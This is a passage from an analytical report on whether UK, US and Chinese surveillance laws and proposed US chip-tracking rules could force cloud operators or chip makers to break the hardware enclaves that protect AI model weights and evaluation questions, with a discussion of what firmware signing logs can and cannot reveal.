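British law is more explicit about making companies build surveillance capabilities. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, requiring it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. That help can include removing "electronic protection" that the operator, or someone acting for it, has applied to data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the recipient may not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. The minister can also give a notice to a company outside the UK.

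The Act defines telecommunications services broadly enough that the definition could well cover a cloud operator, but it is doubtful whether it covers a chip maker. A cloud operator could also argue that the customer's enclave applies the encryption, rather than the operator. Enforcing a notice against a company with no British assets would be difficult too.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they know about it. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An operator with servers in China could therefore receive an American order to disclose a file that Chinese law forbids it to disclose.

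Lawyers disagree about whether these duties include installing back doors. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm working for the equipment maker Huawei, told the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018 that they do not. Critics answer that the wording is very broad and that a company would have no realistic way to refuse.

| Law | What it plainly allows | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Demanding data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, in any country | Whether an operator that runs the key service has to decrypt a customer's weights |
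| Section 702 | Collecting a foreign target's communications from a service provider | Whether the provider must build or sign something, and whether a chip maker is a provider |
| All Writs Act | Ordering limited help with a lawful search | Whether a company must write and sign new software |
| Investigatory Powers Act | Making a telecommunications operator able to remove protection it has applied | Whether this includes chip makers and enclaves |
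| Chinese intelligence and data laws | Demanding data and cooperation | Whether cooperation includes installing back doors |

### China's questions about the H20

Governments also worry about what other governments have ordered chip makers to do. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, but its public notice contained no technical evidence. It demanded documentation about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

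NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He urged governments not to require them and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that let the US government obtain a copy of each key. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes his argument that such features would give hackers a way in.

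The denial is credible about what NVIDIA wanted to sell, since a back door would have ruined its business in China. But the firmware is closed, so the regulator could not check the denial independently, and a denial about existing chips does not rule out a future order. In December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee that the US government sets policy and that the company's responsibility is to "comply fully" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was talking about national policy on AI and chip exports, not firmware, and NVIDIA could still fight an order in court, but his statement would do little to reassure a Chinese customer.

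### Location checks in exported chips

The Chinese regulator's suspicion about tracking had some basis in proposed American law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect advanced chips that smugglers have diverted to places such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something as simple as periodic inspections.

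The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) appeared in November. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering it. The head of an AI safety advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple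 of the chip measures would pass.

NVIDIA has begun to require something similar. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a lightweight program on the customer's server that sends basic information to an NVIDIA cloud service. The tool is not a locator built into the chip or a remote switch.

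A location check could help a developer who fears that a thief is answering from another country. In one method, the chip answers a signal from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2

kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. That could rule out a machine on another continent but not one in a workshop across town, and a thief with an extracted chip key could answer from a computer near the server.

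A firmware check would also add closed code beneath the enclave, where a flaw might expose the weights. Inspections would avoid that risk, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the bill would only locate chips, not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. A government could then stop an evaluation by refusing the licence, but that alone would not let it read anything.

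### Three pairs of developers and evaluators

Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a Google model on Google's own cloud. As a foreign government body, the institute could be a target under section 702. The US government could have directed Google to hand over the institute's questions if Google had held them in readable form, which the enclave was supposed to prevent. To read them despite the enclave, the government would have needed Google to certify an unprotected machine or Intel to certify a false key, and either order would have been open to challenge. The enclave therefore gave the institute some legal as well as technical protection. An institute should still not send questions containing its country's secrets to an American company's cloud if it would be unwilling to show them to the US government.

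If the machine were in the institute's country instead, the government that employs the evaluators could order the local operator to open the server room. Current enclaves do not withstand someone tapping the memory, so a US developer should send frontier weights there only if it would trust that government with them.

Suppose a French developer keeps its encrypted weights in an enclave rented from an American operator in Paris. A US warrant could reach the encrypted file, but the operator cannot decrypt it if the key is on the developer's own server in France. The US government would then need either a disputed order or an attack on the machine. Renting from a European operator would avoid the US order to disclose data, but the processors would probably still come from Intel or AMD, and the graphics processors from NVIDIA. The US government could still order one of these chip makers to sign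 a false certificate, though this would be harder than ordering an operator to disclose data.

A Chinese developer may not be able to rent such a machine. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Two American parties using a server in the United States face the least risk from orders to break the enclave. Section 702 does not allow the government to target either of them. Investigators with a valid warrant or subpoena could demand the weights from the developer or the questions from the evaluator, which would be far simpler than forcing Intel to sign a false certificate. They might avoid a direct demand mainly because it would tell the developer or evaluator that the government wanted the material.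 Foreign governments could not lawfully enter the American data centre, but they could still pressure the vendor or operator through its staff and sales in their countries.

### What silence and signing logs are worth

There is no public report of a government ordering a chip vendor to break an enclave. A sceptic can reasonably take this as evidence that it has not happened. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely such an order would be to come out. Suppose the chance that one exists was *p* before anyone looked for reports, and *r* is the chance that an existing order would have become public. After a search finds nothing, the chance is:

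*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, the answer is about 1 per cent. If *p* is the same but *r* is only 10 per cent, the answer is about 9 per cent, so the silence barely lowers the estimate.

Some secret orders become public. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple a technical capability notice over encrypted cloud backups. Two months later a tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search its users' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence, though Yahoo called the report misleading. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, discusses a surveillance court ruling that the press has described but the government has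 not released. We cannot estimate *r* from these examples because nobody can count the orders that stayed secret.

An order to a few engineers at a chip company might also be easier to hide than one that affects a popular consumer product. A government may not even need the vendor's help. If it can order the operator to open the server room, it can use a device like the one described in TEE.fail. A lack of orders to vendors is therefore weak evidence that governments can't get into enclaves.

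Signing logs could raise the risk that a secret order to a vendor is exposed. The vendor would add the hash of every firmware file it signs to a public list that nobody can alter without detection, and a developer would refuse any machine whose firmware was not on the list. Apple uses a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices. A common design combines the entries in pairs until one hash represents the whole list. With this design, proving that a file is in a log of about a million files takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

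A government that wanted special firmware would then have to let the vendor publish the firmware's hash in the log, and researchers might ask why a new file had appeared on a single server. That would deter a government that wants to stay hidden. This safeguard works only if the attestation report contains the firmware's hash. AMD's version numbers are not enough. Independent observers also have to compare copies of the log, or the vendor could show one list to the developer and another to everyone else.

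Even a complete firmware log would not show what closed firmware does. The vendor could describe a back door as a routine security fix and send it to every customer, and nothing would look unusual. A false attestation key would not appear in the log at all, because it needs no new firmware. To make false keys detectable, the vendor would have to log its key certificates too, and one false certificate could easily go unnoticed among millions. The owner of a listed processor might notice a second certificate for its chip. But in a rented data centre the owner is the cloud operator, and the government could order the operator to keep quiet as well.
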